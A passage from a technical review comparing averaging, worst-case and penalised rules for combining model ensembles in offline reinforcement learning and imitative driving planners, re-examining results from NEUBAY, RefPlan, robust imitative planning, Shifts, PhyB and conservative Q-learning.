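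NEUBAY is also not fully neutral. When it trains its value estimates, it draws two from a set of ten and uses the lower one, which is mildly pessimistic about values rather than about models. Replacing this algorithm with a more standard one lowered the D4RL mean to 70.3. Ni and colleagues consider the choice of algorithm secondary, because shortening the simulations hurt performance far more.

A larger weakness is that Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. Many of the competing methods do the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a real user of offline learning could not run those tests. They recommend NEUBAY for tasks that allow adaptation after training, and suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

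### RefPlan: averaging while the agent acts

NEUBAY does its planning in advance and stores the result in a policy. RefPlan, the method of Jeong and colleagues, updates an explicit belief during the task and plans again at every step:

1. Before the task, it trains one network to turn the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a hidden variable $m$, which stands for the kind of environment the agent may be in. Other networks learn to predict the next state and reward for any given $m$.
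2. During the task, it draws several values of $m$ from the current belief.
3. It takes candidate action sequences from a policy that some other method has already learned offline, and simulates each one under each value of $m$.
4. It combines the sequences into one, giving more weight to those with higher returns. The agent carries out the first action, updates its belief and plans again.

With $N$ sequences $a_n$ and $M$ values of $m$, the combined plan is

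$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{nj}\,a_n, \qquad w_{nj} = \frac{e^{\kappa R_{nj}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa R_{ij}}}$$

where $R_{nj}$ is the return of sequence $n$ under value $j$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the plan favours high returns.

Jeong and colleagues compared RefPlan with LOOP, an earlier planner that also improves an existing policy but keeps no belief about the environment. They applied both to five kinds of offline policy on fifteen datasets. RefPlan raised the scores by 11.6% on average and LOOP by 5.3%.

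They also started robots in unfamiliar states. A walking robot with a conservative policy scored 108.9 from its usual starting states, but only 65.0 from states taken from random movements. LOOP raised this to 86.0 and RefPlan to 92.6. RefPlan did best in seven of nine such tests, and LOOP did slightly better in the other two, both with the hopping robot. They then changed the terrain or disabled a joint of a running robot. RefPlan had the highest return in all five variations, with the largest gain on a steep slope (6,238 against 3,245).

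RefPlan needs up to 16 times as many simulations as LOOP, so Jeong and colleagues also tested LOOP with 16 times its usual number. RefPlan still scored higher on all six datasets they tried, but by less than 4 points on five of them. Each result comes from only three training runs.

These experiments support updating beliefs more than dropping pessimism, because RefPlan starts from policies that are mostly conservative and, like LOOP, subtracts a penalty when its models disagree about a plan's return.

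Averaging the actions in its last step is also a weakness. If half the weight goes to passing an obstacle on the left and half to passing it on the right, the averaged plan leads straight into the obstacle. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a single plan at random, in proportion to its weight, may work better when several distinct plans are good.

### Averaging log-likelihoods, densities or utilities

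NEUBAY averages returns, as the Bayesian argument requires. Models of expert driving produce likelihoods instead, and a planner can average those in different ways. The three plans at the roundabout show how much the choice of average matters. The last column uses different scores, invented for comparison, which are each model's estimate of the probability that the plan ends safely. The estimates are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.05 for A; 0.03, 0.90 and 0.05 for B; and 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 for C.

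| Plan | Result | Mean log-likelihood | Mean density | Mean probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | crash | −6.33 | **0.123** | 0.34 |
| B | crash | −6.00 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| C | safe | **−3.33** | 0.039 | **0.88** |

When a planner averages **log-likelihoods**, one very low score can outweigh any number of good ones, because a log-likelihood can fall without limit. If two models gave a plan −1 and the third gave it −100, the mean would be −34 and the plan would rank below all three in the table. Like the worst-case rule, averaging log-likelihoods is therefore vulnerable to one badly trained model.

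Averaging the **densities** has nearly the opposite effect. Model 1 gives plan A a density of $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and this alone is enough to put A first, because a density cannot fall below zero and the other two models can do little to offset it. If $q_k$ is the density under model $k$, and there are $K$ equally weighted models, then

$$\max_k \log q_k - \log K \;\le\; \log\Big(\frac1K\sum_k q_k\Big) \;\le\; \max_k \log q_k$$

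The average density therefore stays within $\log K$ of the best-case score, a gap of at most 1.1 for three models and 1.6 for five. The scores of different plans often differ by much more than that, and the two rules then choose the same plan.

The names can mislead, because the mean density is the posterior predictive, the standard Bayesian forecast of what an expert will do, but Tigas and colleagues call the equivalent rule "Soft Optimistic" and use "Bayes' Optimal" for the average of log-likelihoods. The forecast is reasonable in itself, since an expert may well be more likely to follow plan A precisely than plan C if model 1 has a one-in-three chance of being right. But a passenger cares more about what happens if model 1 is wrong.

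When the planner averages a **bounded utility**, with every score between 0 and 1, each of three equally weighted models can change a plan's average by at most a third. A single model's score therefore can't rule out a plan by itself, or get it chosen when the other models predict danger. Plan C has the highest average because all three models predict that it will be safe.

A utility can also express how bad a crash is compared with a delay. Suppose a quick, safe passage is worth 1, a crash 0, and stopping, which is slow but certain to be safe, 0.99. The planner then stops unless the average probability of a safe passage exceeds 99%. An averaging planner can therefore be very cautious without assuming that its worst model is right, if its probabilities are accurate. If all its models make the same mistake, they may put the risk of a crash well below 1% when the true risk is far higher.

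A model that has learned only how experts drive cannot supply these utilities, because it has no separate estimate of how bad a crash would be. Its designers have to add one or average likelihoods instead. One model's very low score can nearly rule out a plan if they average log-likelihoods, while averaging densities is close to using only the most optimistic model's score.

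## What the driving experiments found

The most direct evidence about these rules in driving comes from one group of researchers, who gave the same models of expert driving to planners that combined the models' scores in different ways. Tigas and colleagues published a first comparison in 2019, and Filos and colleagues published a larger one in 2020. The group calls its averaging and worst-case planners robust imitative planning. In both comparisons, these two planners did much better on roundabouts than an optimistic planner or one that used a single model, but neither comparison shows whether averaging or planning for the worst case is better.

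### How robust imitative planning works

The 2020 version works as follows:

1. CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based driver that acts as the expert, drives around Town 1, a simulated town without roundabouts. The researchers record its routes and what its sensors detect.
2. They train several networks to model the expert's behaviour, each on its own random resample of these recordings.
3. On the road, the planner starts with a rough plan and scores it with every network. It combines the scores and adds a term that rewards plans ending near the destination.
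4. It adjusts the plan in small steps to raise this total. A simple controller then turns the planned positions into steering, throttle and braking.

The chosen plan is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \Big[ \bigoplus_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y) \Big]$$

where $q_k$ is the likelihood under model $k$, $G$ is the goal, and $\bigoplus$ stands for the maximum, the mean or the minimum. The goal term falls with the squared distance between the end of the plan and the goal. If the designer sets a tolerance $\epsilon$, a plan that ends $2\epsilon$ from the goal loses 2 points compared with one that ends exactly there. A loss of that size can change which plan wins, so the tolerance can matter as much as the rule.

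The rule also affects the search. Under the worst-case rule, each adjustment to the plan raises the score from the least favourable model until another model becomes the least favourable. The best-case rule instead raises the score from the model that already scores the plan highest, which usually increases that model's lead, so the final plan can depend heavily on the starting plan.

Filos and colleagues illustrate their method with three models and three plans, of which only the third is safe. The models give the first plan likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the second 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the third 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The worst-case rule selects the third plan because it has the highest minimum, but averaging the likelihoods or their logarithms would also select it. Under the best-case rule, the first and third plans tie at 0.6. The example therefore supports combining the models, but not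 preferring pessimism to averaging.

### Off-road plans in 2019

Tigas and colleagues recorded 80,000 scenes in CARLA's Town 1 and used 80% of them for training. They tested on scenes from four other CARLA towns and from roundabouts. Their planner chose from a fixed library of 128 plans instead of adjusting its plans, which made planning about 400 times faster.

This was an open-loop test, meaning the car did not carry out the plans. The researchers compared each chosen plan with a stored map and counted how often the plans left the road. They also gave the planner the position the autopilot had reached at the end of the same stretch, so the planner knew where a good plan should end and had to find only the path and timing.

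They compared six rules, including "soft" versions of optimism and pessimism. Soft optimism is equivalent to averaging the densities. Soft pessimism uses the score

$$-\log \sum_k \frac{1}{q_k(y)}$$

The largest term in this sum comes from the model that gives the plan the lowest density. With $K$ models, the sum is at most $K$ times that term, so the score is never more than $\log K$ below the worst-case score. These are the results on roundabouts:

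| Rule | Plans that left the road |
|---|---|
| One model | 68.0% |
| Best case | 65.7% |
| Soft optimism (average density) | 65.9% |
| Average log-likelihood | 32.1% |
| Soft pessimism | 31.4% |
| Worst case | 32.0% |

The last three rules roughly halved the number of off-road plans. Averaging log-likelihoods did as well as pessimism, but averaging densities did as badly as optimism, as the inequality in the previous section suggests.

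On roundabouts, the optimistic planner produced slightly fewer off-road plans than a planner using a single model, so following the most confident model was about as dangerous as following an arbitrary one, though Tigas and colleagues describe the results of optimism as catastrophic.

In the five towns, including the training town, averaging log-likelihoods appears to have done clearly better than pessimism, with roughly 40% fewer off-road plans in most of them. Pessimism may have done worse because it takes the minimum, which depends on only one model at a time and so keeps more of that model's random error. The paper prints each percentage with an error equal to the percentage itself, which must be a mistake, so the table doesn't show how much the results might vary by chance.

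### Predicting real drivers' routes

Filos and colleagues first tested their planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Each planner had to predict the route that a vehicle took. The table gives the errors as distances in metres between the predicted and actual positions, both averaged over the whole route and at its end.

| Planner | Boston, average error | Boston, final error | Singapore, final error |
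|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.64 | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Average | 3.39 | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Worst case | 3.29 | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The order is the same in every column, and the paper's standard errors are at most 0.13 metres. Pessimism did slightly better than averaging. Optimism did better than a single model, which we would not expect if optimism were simply the most dangerous rule.

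However, this test is weak evidence of how the planners perform on unfamiliar roads, because Filos and colleagues used the dataset's standard split and could not ensure that the test scenes differed in kind from the training scenes. The planners also were not given a goal, so some of the error comes from not knowing where the driver wanted to go. Finally, a plan can be several metres from the driver's route and still be safe, for example if the car waits for a gap that the driver chose to take.

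### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator to test planners directly on unfamiliar roads. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the planner controls the car. A small error can take the car to a position the expert never reached, and the planner has to continue from there.

The benchmark has 27 routes of four kinds, and each planner drove every route ten times with a different random start to the simulation. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The numbers of successful runs below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

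| Task | Runs | One model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 70 | 52 (74%) | 48 (69%) | 59 (84%) | 61 (87%) |
| Busy town | 110 | 52 (47%) | 56 (51%) | 71 (65%) | 69 (63%) |
| Hills | 40 | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) | 39 (98%) | 35 (88%) |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 10 (20%) | 3 (6%) | 19 (38%) | 21 (42%) |
| All tasks | 270 | 142 (53%) | 137 (51%) | 188 (70%) | 186 (69%) |

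Averaging and pessimism each did better than the other two planners on all four tasks. Across the benchmark, averaging had 46 more successful runs than a single model, and pessimism had 44 more. These results are the paper's strongest evidence for combining the models cautiously.

Optimism was clearly the worst rule only on roundabouts, where it completed 3 of 50 runs, compared with 10 for a single model. It had slightly fewer successes than the single model on unusual turns, and slightly more on hills and in the busy town. The roundabout result fits the explanation that a network can be very confident about a bad plan on a road unlike any in its training data. But the hills and unusual turns were also absent from the training data, and optimism was not clearly the worst rule there.

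The difference between averaging and pessimism is much smaller, at 2 runs out of 270 in total. Averaging had four more successes on hills and two more in the busy town, while pessimism had two more on each of the other tasks.

The paper reports its error figures as standard errors, but they match the standard deviations of the success rate over the ten trials. For example, if 3 successes on roundabouts came in separate trials, the success rate would be 20% in three trials and 0% in seven. The standard deviation of those ten rates is 9.66, exactly the figure in the paper. The standard error of a mean over ten trials is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about three. On hills, the mean success rate is therefore 97.5% with a standard error of 2.5 for averaging, and 87.5% with a standard error of 4.2 for pessimism. The gap of 10 points is about twice its own standard error of 4.9, so it is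 only weak evidence for averaging.

The same figures show that the difference between the two rules on roundabouts comes from just one trial under each rule. Each trial covered five routes. Pessimism's mean of 42% and standard deviation of 6.32 are possible only if the car completed two routes in nine trials and three in the other. Averaging had a mean of 38% and the same standard deviation, so the car must have completed two routes in nine trials and one in the other.

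This regularity also suggests that the shape of the route mattered more than the random start. If the car nearly always completes the same two routes and fails on the other three, fifty runs provide little more information than five. The standard error describes how much the results would vary if the same car drove those five routes again. It doesn't account for how the car would do on other roundabouts, or for the randomness in training, which could give another ensemble different weaknesses.

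The number of infractions per kilometre gives a slightly different picture:

| Task | One model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 5.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Busy town | 8.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Hills | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Roundabouts | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Pessimism had the lowest infraction rate of the four methods on every task except hills. Averaging had more infractions than a single model on unusual turns, although it completed more runs. These results are some evidence that pessimistic planners drive more safely, but the rates vary widely between trials. For averaging on roundabouts, the standard deviation is 5.6, which is larger than the mean.

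Filos and colleagues also say that their planners consistently outperform earlier methods on unfamiliar roads. On roundabouts, the best of those methods completed 20% of the runs, no more than the single model. But in the busy town, one earlier method, the teacher in a system called Learning by Cheating, completed 65%, about the same as averaging and slightly more than pessimism. The teacher gets exact information about the scene from the simulator, while the student that learns from it relies on a camera and completed only 20% of the busy-town runs. The teacher completed no runs on roundabouts, so exact information was not enough to handle an unfamiliar road layout.

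Even the best rule failed on 58% of roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues recognise that these results are not good enough for real driving, and developed another version that gets help from an expert when the models disagree.

How the planner searched for plans also mattered. Choosing from a library of 64 plans was about 20 times faster than adjusting a plan step by step. The library did just as well on familiar roads but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. It came from driving in Town 1, so it may have lacked a plan that fitted a roundabout, in which case no rule for choosing among its plans could have picked a safe one there.

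### Swapped labels in the example code

A blog post by Filos and colleagues includes a short piece of code that combines the scores. The code negates each score and searches for the plan with the lowest result. This is a common way to write a maximisation problem, but it also swaps the roles of the minimum and the maximum.

The branch labelled "pessimism", which is meant to apply the worst-case rule, takes the minimum of the reversed scores. In the roundabout example, plan A's scores of −1, −10 and −8 become 1, 10 and 8. The minimum is 1, which corresponds to −1, the highest original score. This branch therefore applies the best-case rule, and the branch labelled "optimism" applies the worst-case rule. The average is the same either way. To be pessimistic, the code would have to take the maximum of the reversed scores.

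This mistake doesn't show that the published results have the wrong labels. The code in the post is only a sketch and can't have produced those results, because it never adds the models' scores to the list it later combines and leaves out the step that changes the plan. The results also follow the expected pattern, with pessimism completing 42% of the roundabout runs in the CARNOVEL table and optimism only 6%. The 2019 workshop paper, which used a different search, also found optimism much worse on roundabouts.

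The researchers released their full software as a package called OATomobile. A copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, sets up a planner with four models and selects the option "WCM", short for "worst case model". The name doesn't establish which rule the planner applies, so it is worth testing the package on a small table of scores with a known answer before using it for a new comparison.

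### Averaging and a penalty in new cities

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar method on a much larger scale. The test is not fully independent, because Gal and Tigas worked on both *Shifts* and robust imitative planning. The data come from the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex and include 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places. The models take the first five seconds of a scene as input and predict where other vehicles will go in the next five.

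Malinin and colleagues trained the models on dry-weather scenes from Moscow and tested them on new scenes from Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of which included rain or snow. Each model proposed ten routes for a vehicle, every model scored all the proposals, and the system kept the five routes with the best combined scores.

The experiments compared two ways to combine the scores, averaging the log-likelihoods and subtracting one standard deviation from that average. The second is the uncertainty penalty with $\beta = 1$, which the paper calls "Lower Quartile" although it is not a quartile. The experiments did not test the strict minimum or maximum.

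The next table gives the results for the two unfamiliar cities. The error is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual routes, with more weight on higher-scored predictions. Malinin and colleagues used two kinds of network, a simple imitation network and the more complex Deep Imitative Model, which robust imitative planning also builds on.

| Models and rule | Simple imitation network | Deep Imitative Model |
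|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.407 | 1.883 |
| Five models, average | 1.299 | 1.754 |
| Five models, average minus one standard deviation | 1.303 | 1.757 |

Using five models instead of one reduced the error by 10 to 13 centimetres. The choice between the two rules changed the error by less than half a centimetre. The kind of network made a larger difference, about 45 centimetres, though the Deep Imitative Model did better on the closest of its five predictions.

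The design of the test may explain why the rules gave such similar results. The models proposed the routes themselves, so many of the worst plans never became candidates. Averaging log-likelihoods is already cautious. Since the system kept five routes, a rule that only changed their order would have had a small effect on the error. The choice of rule could matter more for a planner that must commit to one route.

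The unfamiliar cities were only somewhat harder. With five simple networks and the average rule, the error rose from 1.03 metres in Moscow to 1.30 metres in the other two cities. A car trained in a town without roundabouts faces a much greater change when it reaches its first roundabout. The test therefore doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty or a strict minimum would make a difference there.

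Malinin and colleagues also turned the combined scores into a measure of uncertainty about each prediction. This measure barely separated the unfamiliar scenes from the Moscow ones. In random pairs with one scene of each kind, the unfamiliar scene had the higher uncertainty only 51% to 55% of the time. They suggest that drivers' behavior may be highly random in all the scenes, which would hide the effect of a new city.

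The measure was much better at finding bad predictions. The researchers replaced predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked how the total error fell. For the five simple networks with the average rule, the error, scored using likelihood, started at 65.2 and averaged 10.6 over the whole process. If the predictions had been replaced in a random order, the average would have been about half the starting error, or 32.6. A planner could therefore use such a measure to decide which predictions to distrust, even if it does not show whether the car is in a new city.

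### Failures in ordinary traffic

An independent test found robust imitative planning less reliable than a single model. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Bahari and colleagues (2021) used robust imitative planning as a baseline for their own method. They used the OATomobile package to test each planner on 100 driving tasks in Town 1, where they had collected the training data, and 100 in Town 2.

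The experiments measured two kinds of failure. A car could collide with another car, or it could stop and stay almost motionless for at least 15 seconds until time ran out. The second failure is called the inertia problem.

| Planner | Town 1: stuck | Town 1: collision | Town 1: total | Town 2: stuck | Town 2: collision | Town 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 40% | 25% | 65% | 30% | 44% | 74% |
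| Robust imitative planning | 42% | 35% | 77% | 43% | 40% | 83% |
| One model's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 31% | 38% |

Robust imitative planning failed more often than the single model in both towns. It even failed more often than a car that followed the single model's path at a constant speed regardless of traffic. In Town 2, the result looks like excessive caution, because the car got stuck more often and had slightly fewer collisions. But in Town 1, it had ten percentage points more collisions and got stuck about equally often, so caution doesn't explain the failures there.

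Samsami and colleagues do not specify whether they used the average or the worst-case rule, so the test cannot show which rule caused the problem. If the 100 tasks in each town count as independent, the gap between the single model and robust imitative planning is about 1.9 standard errors in Town 1 and 1.6 in Town 2, so neither result is conclusive by itself. Researchers also often spend more effort tuning their own method than competing ones, which is a reason for caution about the CARNOVEL results too.

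Most CARNOVEL tasks test whether a car can follow an unfamiliar road, while the benchmark from Samsami and colleagues tests how it reacts to other traffic and does not count leaving the road as a failure. An ensemble can help with following the road if its members disagree about where the road leads, but it helps less with reacting to traffic if they have all learned the same faulty behavior.

The inertia problem is probably such a habit. In recordings of expert driving, a car that is standing still usually remains still a moment later. A network can learn to predict the car's next move from its current speed, without learning that the expert is waiting for the car in front. If every network in the ensemble learns this shortcut, they will all give staying still a high score after the road has cleared, and the best-case, average and worst-case rules will all keep the car where it is.

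Samsami and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping the path from a single imitation model but setting the speed with a separate network. They compressed an overhead view of the traffic into 128 variables and tested which of them helped predict the expert's speed. Only two did, and both mainly reflected the cars in front. With a small network that used only these two variables, and no ensemble, the failure rate fell from 65% to 20% in Town 1 and from 74% to 38% in Town 2.

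## Whether one degree of caution suits every dataset

The driving experiments mostly compared planners that averaged their models with planners that took the minimum. An uncertainty penalty allows many degrees of caution, so its designer has to decide how much to subtract. This is hardest when a planner learns from a fixed dataset, because the designer can't try several settings in the real world and keep the best. NEUBAY, which subtracts nothing, was competitive on data from poor or moderately varied behaviour but usually did worse than conservative methods on narrow data. The right penalty may therefore depend on the dataset.

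### How much to subtract

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that some pessimism is what makes learning from fixed data reliable. Let $V(y)$ be the true value of plan $y$, $\hat V(y)$ the score the planner uses, $y^*$ the best plan and $\hat y$ the plan with the highest score. They prove that

$$V(y^*) - V(\hat y) \;\le\; \min_y\Big\{\big[V(y^*) - V(y)\big] + \big[V(y) - \hat V(y)\big]\Big\} + \max_y\big[\hat V(y) - V(y)\big]$$

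The first part is small if at least one good plan gets a fair score, and a few expert recordings may be enough for that. The second part is small only if no plan gets a score that is much too high, which may require data about every plan. Overestimates are therefore more dangerous than underestimates.

Suppose $\mu(y)$ is the largest plausible error in the estimate for plan $y$, and the planner subtracts $\alpha\mu(y)$ from it, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The limit on the loss becomes

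$$\min_y\Big\{V(y^*) - V(y) + (1+\alpha)\,\mu(y)\Big\} + (1-\alpha)\max_y \mu(y)$$

In the logbook example, the delivery robot chose between a main road worth 5 deliveries a day, with 100 days of records, and twenty back streets worth 3, with one day of records each. If $\mu$ is three standard errors, it equals 0.6 for the road and 6 for a back street. In the last column of the table, one back street is really worth 8 instead of 3.

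| $\alpha$ | Standard errors subtracted | Limit on the loss | Chooses a worse back street | Finds the street worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 96% | 72% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4.8 | 44% | 66% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3.0 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2% | 12% |

The limit on the loss never rises as $\alpha$ increases, because no plan's uncertainty exceeds the largest uncertainty among the plans. Choosing $\alpha$ by this limit alone would therefore always lead to full pessimism. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best value to lie between the extremes, and the last two columns suggest why. Subtracting the first standard error more than halves the chance of a bad choice and hardly affects the chance of finding the valuable street. Subtracting a third standard error prevents few further bad choices but cuts the chance of finding that street from 38% to 12%.

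A worst-case limit matters more if real problems are close to the worst case. Buckman and colleagues argue that they tend to be, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is little data on most policies. Under these conditions the optimizer's curse does the most harm to a planner without a penalty. The argument is weaker for data that cover a wide range of behaviour.

### From recklessness to imitation

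Many conservative methods do not estimate uncertainty at all. They penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the data, which Buckman and colleagues call a proximal penalty. In each state it equals

$$\alpha\,\frac{d(\pi, \pi_D)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $d$ is the share of probability that policy $\pi$ moves away from the recorded actions, $\pi_D$. With $\alpha = 0$ the policy trusts the data's estimates completely, however few records lie behind them. As $\alpha$ grows, the policy departs from the recorded behaviour only for larger and larger predicted gains.

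Even a small $\alpha$ makes this penalty large enough to prevent any departure from the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total return is at most 100, so no change of action can gain more than that. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty for a complete change of action is already $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. At this value and above, the policy copies the data, although $\alpha$ nominally runs up to 1. More data doesn't reduce this penalty, whereas a penalty for uncertainty shrinks as the estimates improve.

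Buckman and colleagues tested a proximal penalty on four small video games, using 500,000 recorded steps from policies that ranged from nearly optimal to random. Learning without the penalty worked well on varied data but badly on data from a nearly optimal player. The pessimistic learner, which used the penalty, imitated the good player and improved somewhat on the more random ones. In the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while the learner without the penalty came close to optimal play on moderately random data. The researchers used the same penalty weight for all four games and tuned their settings only on Breakout.

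As Buckman and colleagues point out, tuning $\alpha$ for each game would require trials in the environment, which the problem forbids.

### Two routes with unequal records

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory favours pessimism in the first place. They study a slot machine with several arms and a fixed record of past pulls. For each arm, a rule takes the average payout $\hat\mu_i$ over $n_i$ recorded pulls and chooses the arm with the highest value of

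$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here a negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, a positive one optimistic, and zero neutral. Every rule in this family is provably nearly minimax optimal, as long as $\alpha$ stays within the usual width of a confidence interval. Its loss on the worst possible problem is then within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve. The worst case depends mainly on the arm with the fewest records, and changing $\alpha$ adds no data about that arm.

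Rules with similar guarantees can still behave differently, as an example with two routes shows. Suppose the true average is 5 deliveries a day on one route and 4 on the other, and daily results have a standard deviation of 2. The log covers 100 days on one route and 4 days on the other, so the standard errors are 0.2 and 1. The optimistic robot adds one standard error to each route's logged average, and the pessimistic robot subtracts one.

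| Rule | Chooses the better route if it has 100 days of records | If it has 4 days | Larger of the two losses | Larger loss after dividing by the better route's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 58% | 96% | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 84% | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic | 96% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.4 |

A wrong choice loses one delivery a day, so the average daily loss equals the chance of choosing wrongly. The pessimistic robot does best when the better route has the long record, and the optimistic robot does best when the better route has the short one. The neutral robot has the lowest worst-case loss. The others' worst-case losses are less than three times as large, a difference that isn't reflected in the theorem.

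Pessimism beats neutrality on average only if the chance that the better route has the long record exceeds about 68%. A log from a competent driver, who would mostly take good routes, probably meets this condition, but a log from a driver who avoided the better route does not.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, with fixed data, no rule does nearly as well as the best reasonable rule on every problem. For any rule, there is some problem on which its loss is many times larger than that of another minimax-optimal rule, and this ratio can grow without limit as the data increase. With 16 times as many days on both routes, the neutral robot almost never chooses the wrong route, but when the better route has the longer record, it still errs about 35 times as often as the pessimistic robot. The result does not apply to a gambler who can keep pulling arms, because the gambler can collect the missing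 data.

### Why pessimism may still be the better bet

Pessimism compares better with optimism when there are many arms. A pessimistic rule needs plentiful data on only one good arm, whereas an optimistic rule needs it on every arm that is clearly worse than its choice, because any arm with little data may look attractive. Xiao and colleagues compare the two rules' guarantees when a random subset of arms has plentiful data and the rest have one pull each. Pessimism has the better guarantee at least half the time with two arms, and at least 99.6% of the time with ten arms, five of which have plentiful data.

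Their simulations agree with this comparison of guarantees. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100%. A driving planner that chooses among thousands of plans is closer to the problems with many arms than to a choice between two routes. However, real datasets do not cover a random subset of plans. In another simulation with 100 arms, the data contained few pulls of the best arms and many of the others, and optimism did best.

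Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that distinguishes between the rules. It divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if one already knew which arm was best. The last column of the table applies this to the two-route example, using the better route's standard error as a rough measure of the difficulty. The pessimistic robot has the smallest relative loss and the optimistic robot the largest. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in general, pessimism is nearly optimal under this criterion, while the other two rules can have far larger relative losses.

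The criterion penalizes a planner only slightly for missing a good option that the data barely cover. That is reasonable if the designer wants performance in line with the quality of the data, but less so if the data come from poor behaviour and the goal is to find something better. Jin and colleagues also measure loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy, so their optimality result doesn't conflict with Xiao's finding that all three rules are nearly minimax optimal.

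*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about sequences of decisions. Its guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm requires as much data as its guarantee for one that fits a model and plans as if the model were correct. The advantage of pessimism again comes from a weighted criterion.

### Adjusting caution with an ensemble

PhyB, Lin and colleagues' method, takes a weighted average over the least favourable models. During training it repeatedly draws ten models at random from a larger pool and keeps five of them for each action. Another training term keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so the policy improves in small steps.

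Lin and colleagues prove that keeping more of the ten models never lowers the estimated value of a policy, so it makes the planner less pessimistic. They tested the effect on recordings that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, using the same scale as the earlier D4RL results.

| Models kept out of ten | Hopping robot | Walking robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 116.5 | 112.4 | 109.4 |
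| 6 | 116.8 | 113.5 | 109.7 |
| 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |

Less pessimism gave a higher score every time. The least cautious setting tested, in which the planner draws only five models and keeps them all, scored highest on all three robots.

The constant $\lambda$ in the weights also affects the degree of caution. Lin and colleagues conclude that planners should be less pessimistic when the data are better. Their results on purely expert data support this. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.33 to 1, which reduces pessimism by spreading the weight more evenly, improved the scores of all three robots by 1% to 5%. The evidence is mixed on data from random behaviour, where more pessimism raised one robot's score by 3%, lowered another's by 5% and left the third almost unchanged.

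NEUBAY and PhyB differ in how cautious they are to begin with, which could explain why NEUBAY's weaker results on narrow data from fairly good behaviour seemed to support the opposite conclusion. A little caution can help NEUBAY, while PhyB is already quite cautious and can benefit from being less so. Designers therefore need to know how cautious the rest of a method is before they can choose a penalty based on a label such as "expert data".

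Lin and colleagues used the same number of models for every dataset in their main comparison. PhyB averaged 91.0 over eighteen D4RL datasets and scored highest on twelve, while the next best method averaged 88.2 and MOReL averaged 65.1. Replacing the weighted average with a single model from the pessimistic subset lowered the mean over twelve of the datasets from 103.1 to 92.0, which is good evidence for using several pessimistic predictions instead of one.

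Another test used a simulated task in which an agent has to sell a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates at random. PhyB scored 101.6, well above MOPO's 64.7. But two other methods scored 100.4 and 99.6, and PhyB's lead over them is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

### Conservative learning from real traffic

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots, although researchers have also adapted MOPO's penalty for real ones. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) tested conservative Q-learning on recordings of real traffic from the self-driving car company Waymo. This method estimates the long-term value of each action. During training, it adds a term that lowers the estimates for actions in general and raises them for the recorded ones, so an unfamiliar action needs strong evidence to get a high estimate.

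The baseline was a planner trained by imitation learning on the same recordings, with the same network design. Both planners then drove in 1,000 new scenarios in a simulator built around Waymo's data.

| Planner | Successful runs | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The conservative planner was far better than the imitator, but caution may not be the main reason. The planner also learned from a reward for following the route, keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly, while the imitator received no reward. Guillen-Perez kept the weight of the conservative term at 10 and did not report a version without the term. The results therefore favour conservative reinforcement learning over plain imitation but do not show how much pessimism is best.

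In at least 41% of the scenarios, the conservative planner failed without colliding or leaving the road. Too much caution could cause such failures, for example if the car fell behind the expert, but so could a poor choice of reward. Testing several penalty weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Choosing the degree of caution later

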